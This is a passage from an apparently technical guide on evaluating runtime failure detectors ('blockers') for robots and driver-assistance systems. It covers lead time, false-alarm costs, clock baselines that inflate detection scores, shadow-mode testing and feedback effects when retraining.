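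Reviewers also need a definition of when a failure starts that suits the blocker. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) gives a language model written instructions for marking the start of a robot's failure. The model must choose one frame, cite visible evidence and state its confidence, which would be good practice for human reviewers too. But the instructions define the start as the first irreversible mistake or the point where the robot clearly can't recover, and a blocker that acted then would often be too late.

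The larger the typical gap between two reviewers' marks for the same clip, the larger the timing difference between two blockers must also be for the later tests to show it.

### Measuring whether the blocker acts in time

Three numbers describe a blocker's performance better than its agreement with overseers:

- Lead time is the last moment at which the blocker's response would still avert the harm, minus the moment when the blocker acts. A negative value means that it acted too late.
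- The share of hazards caught in time is the number with a lead time of zero or more, divided by all hazards, including those the blocker never flagged.
- False alarms per hour is the number of separate needless stops, divided by the hours of operation.

The last measure is useful because even a small error rate can cause frequent stops. A blocker that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so separate false alarms on one decision in a thousand would stop the robot 36 times an hour.

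Measuring lead time requires knowing the deadline, the last moment when stopping would still prevent the failure. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) used binary search to find it for a robot arm that carries objects on a flat tray at full speed. After an object fell off, they repeated the same motion with an emergency stop at different times until they found the latest stop that kept the object on the tray. They did this in simulation and on a real robot, where they had to put the object back by hand for each attempt. They then trained a network to use two cameras and the arm's movements to predict how close the robot was to the deadline.

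On 254 real motions, the network's precision was 94.4% and its recall 98.5%. Recall is normally the share of failures caught, but Shangguan and colleagues count late alarms as false alarms and leave them out of recall. Even if every false alarm was really a late alarm, the network caught about 93% of failures in time. This is an excellent result for a narrow task with one object and one way to fail.

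Other studies use different reference points, so their results are not directly comparable. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) train a detector that monitors activity inside a robot's neural network. To do this, they set the onset of a failure at the earlier of two points: the last time the robot drops the object, or the step by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached the first stage that the failed run never reaches. An alarm soon after this onset would look early, but it could still come after the object has fallen.

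*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) measures how long before a collision its model predicts it. The model predicted 89.5% of 200 collisions at least half a second ahead, and 58.5% at least two seconds ahead. A car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and braking at 6 metres per second squared has to start braking 1.25 seconds before it would otherwise hit. At that speed, many of the warnings counted in the half-second figure would come too late to stop the car.

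### Alarms that only measure time

Many robotics studies count a failure as detected if the alarm sounds at any point in the failed run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this rule, though it reports the detection time separately. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an alarm set to sound at a fixed time can score well under this rule. Robots usually stop when they succeed, while failed runs continue to a time limit, so an alarm that sounds after most successful runs have ended will identify the failures without using any sensor.

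Li and colleagues tested this on FIPER, a detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). FIPER sounds an alarm when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions become erratic, and it predicted 91% of failures in its developers' tests. Li and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone. On a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, FIPER scored 0.712 and the clock scored 0.971. In a separate experiment with 816 new runs, letting successful runs stop early, with nothing else changed, raised the clock's score from 0.500 to 0.965.

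Comparing runs that are still in progress at the same moment fixes this, because a detector that used only elapsed time would then score 0.5. A quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER scored 0.533 on the pushing task and between 0.547 and 0.669 on three others, so it detects something, but much less than the original scores suggest. In takeover records, run length can also reveal the label, but there the dangerous runs are the shorter ones, because overseers end them early.

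### Whether acting on an alarm helps

An early and correct alarm is useful only if the blocker's response improves the outcome. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RESCUE* by saving a simulated robot's state throughout each run and restarting it from those points many times with different responses. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 had any saved point from which the robot was likely enough to succeed by carrying on. When it could also follow a short script that made it pause, release the object and back away, the number rose to 34. The deadline for intervening therefore depends on the response, and the engineer has to measure it with the response the blocker will use.

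False alarms can cancel the benefit. If a share *p* of runs fail and the blocker flags a share *d* of those failures, acting on its alarms is worthwhile as long as the share of good runs it interrupts stays below

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *d* × (saving per flagged failure) / (cost per false alarm)

One of the tested monitors sounded an alarm when the arm had stopped moving. In the setting above, 13.7% of runs failed, and the monitor flagged 87.9% of those. Stopping a failing run early saved 0.09 times the cost of a reset, while a false alarm cost 1.24 times as much as a reset. Stopping on the monitor's alarms would therefore have reduced the total cost only if its false alarm rate was below 1.0%, and its rate was 7.25%. Standard detection and timing measures favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of 15 cost comparisons clearly showed that stopping and resetting on their alarms cost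 less than never intervening.

This result depends on the failures being minor, since every one was a robot that ran out of time. Suppose instead that one run in a thousand endangers a person, the blocker prevents half of these accidents, and an accident is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop. The blocker would then be worth using at any false alarm rate below about 50%. Few operators would tolerate so many stops, so the practical limit may be lower. In a road test, 14 drivers rated the warnings from Wang and colleagues' *TriDrive* as more timely than the existing system's, but also more annoying.

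A better response can also make an imperfect alarm worthwhile. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), when a simulated robot arm is likely to fail, it retraces its recent movement and tries again. This cut failures by 19% to 48% on a set of long tasks. *CheckVLA* (2026) rewrites the rest of the robot's planned actions after an alarm, which raised success under disturbances from 28.6% to 47.6%, with a harm rate of 2.8%. An evaluation should report both the change in success and the harm rate, because a blocker can rescue some runs and ruin others.

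### Silent running

Staged hazards and simulation provide known onsets and deadlines, but they can't reproduce everything that happens in ordinary use. In silent running, also called shadow mode, the blocker runs on the real system and the software records the blocker's decisions without acting on them. The overseer stays in charge and shouldn't see those decisions, since a warning light would change when people take over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this stage after simulator tests and before a limited release.

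If the overseer took over soon after a silent stop, reviewers can establish the onset and the deadline and calculate the blocker's lead time. If nobody took over, the stop was either a false alarm or a response to a danger the overseer missed, and only a review can determine which. Counting all such stops as false alarms would again penalise the blocker for doing better than people. The engineer should count only the first silent stop in each episode, because a real stop would have changed what happened next.

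Silent running measures false alarms well because ordinary operation provides many uneventful hours. It is a slow way to measure how many hazards the blocker catches. If a serious hazard occurs about once every 50 hours, 1,000 hours will contain only about 20.

In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recovered the predictions a driver-assistance system had logged about its own disengagement and compared them with what drivers did. The predictions had an average precision of 0.293, against 0.122 for guessing and 0.771 for a simple model trained on such data. The test covered only a few trips and treated takeovers as the correct answer, so neither the system's score nor the model's shows how well it recognised danger.

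The same study shows how a blocker trained on driving logs can come to rely on the driver's own reactions. Its data contain 1,793 takeovers by drivers in ordinary traffic. At one false alarm per hour, the best model caught 28% of them, but its inputs included the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel. When the researchers removed those signals and ended each recording at least a second before the driver acted, models caught at most 2%. Takeovers for reasons other than danger may be impossible to predict from the road, which would explain part of the drop. But a blocker that relies on the driver's braking will fail once nobody is in the driver's seat, so an audit should remove every input that comes from the overseer.

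### Results for each group, and the decision to rely on the blocker

A single average can hide the errors that the labels are most likely to contain, so the engineer should break the results down in three ways. One is to leave one overseer's labels out of training and test on the hazards that person watched, which checks whether the blocker depends on particular overseers. Some tasks depend heavily on the individual. In Wang and colleagues' *BATON* data, predictions of when drivers would switch the automation on scored about 0.2 higher for drivers seen in training than for new ones, but the difference was only about 0.05 for detecting takeovers.

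Time on shift matters because tired overseers fail to label the hazards typical of late hours. If the blocker catches 90% of staged hazards from the first hour of a shift but only 40% of those typical of the third, labels for late hazards were probably missing from its training data. The reason for intervention matters most for false alarms. If most needless stops happen when the robot is slow or waiting, takeovers for slow progress have probably contaminated the danger labels. These groups soon become small, so each result needs to be reported with its number of hazards.

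How good the blocker has to be depends on its job. A blocker that assists an overseer is useful if it catches hazards the overseer misses, without raising so many false alarms that the overseer starts to ignore it. In the delivery robot example, the copying blocker would catch none of the 10 hazards the overseers missed, while the early one would catch 8. A blocker that replaces the overseer must do at least as well on the same hazards, including unfamiliar ones. A blocker that catches all 20 hazards in a staged test could still have a true catch rate of 86%. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of hazards of that kind, it would have to catch 59 out of 59.

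### How the blocker changes the next dataset

Once the blocker is in use, it prevents the events that would show whether it was right. If it stops a robot at a doorway where nothing would have happened, the record looks the same as if it had prevented a collision. If the engineer then labels the stop "dangerous" and retrains the blocker, the false alarm becomes a training example that supports the same mistake. The blocker may become more confident each time, although no person has judged the doorway dangerous.

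Human stops already remove evidence in this way. A blocker that acts earlier than people did would leave even fewer recorded moments between when a danger begins and the stop.

Overseers' labels also change once the blocker is running, because people no longer need to take over in the situations it handles. A new log therefore contains few human interventions there. If the engineer retrains on the new log alone and counts only human interventions as danger, the blocker can unlearn the hazards it was best at stopping. To prevent this, the log should record whether a person or the blocker intervened. The engineer should also keep the old human labels and treat the blocker's own stops as unlabelled until someone reviews them.

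To find false alarms, the engineer can let a small random share of blocked actions go ahead where a mistake would do little damage and an overseer is ready. Suppose the blocker would stop the robot at a doorway 200 times, and the software lets 10 of those, chosen at random, proceed. If one needs a takeover, the estimated danger rate is 10%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. Where a mistake could injure someone, the engineer should instead replay the blocked actions in simulation or stage the situation with a dummy.
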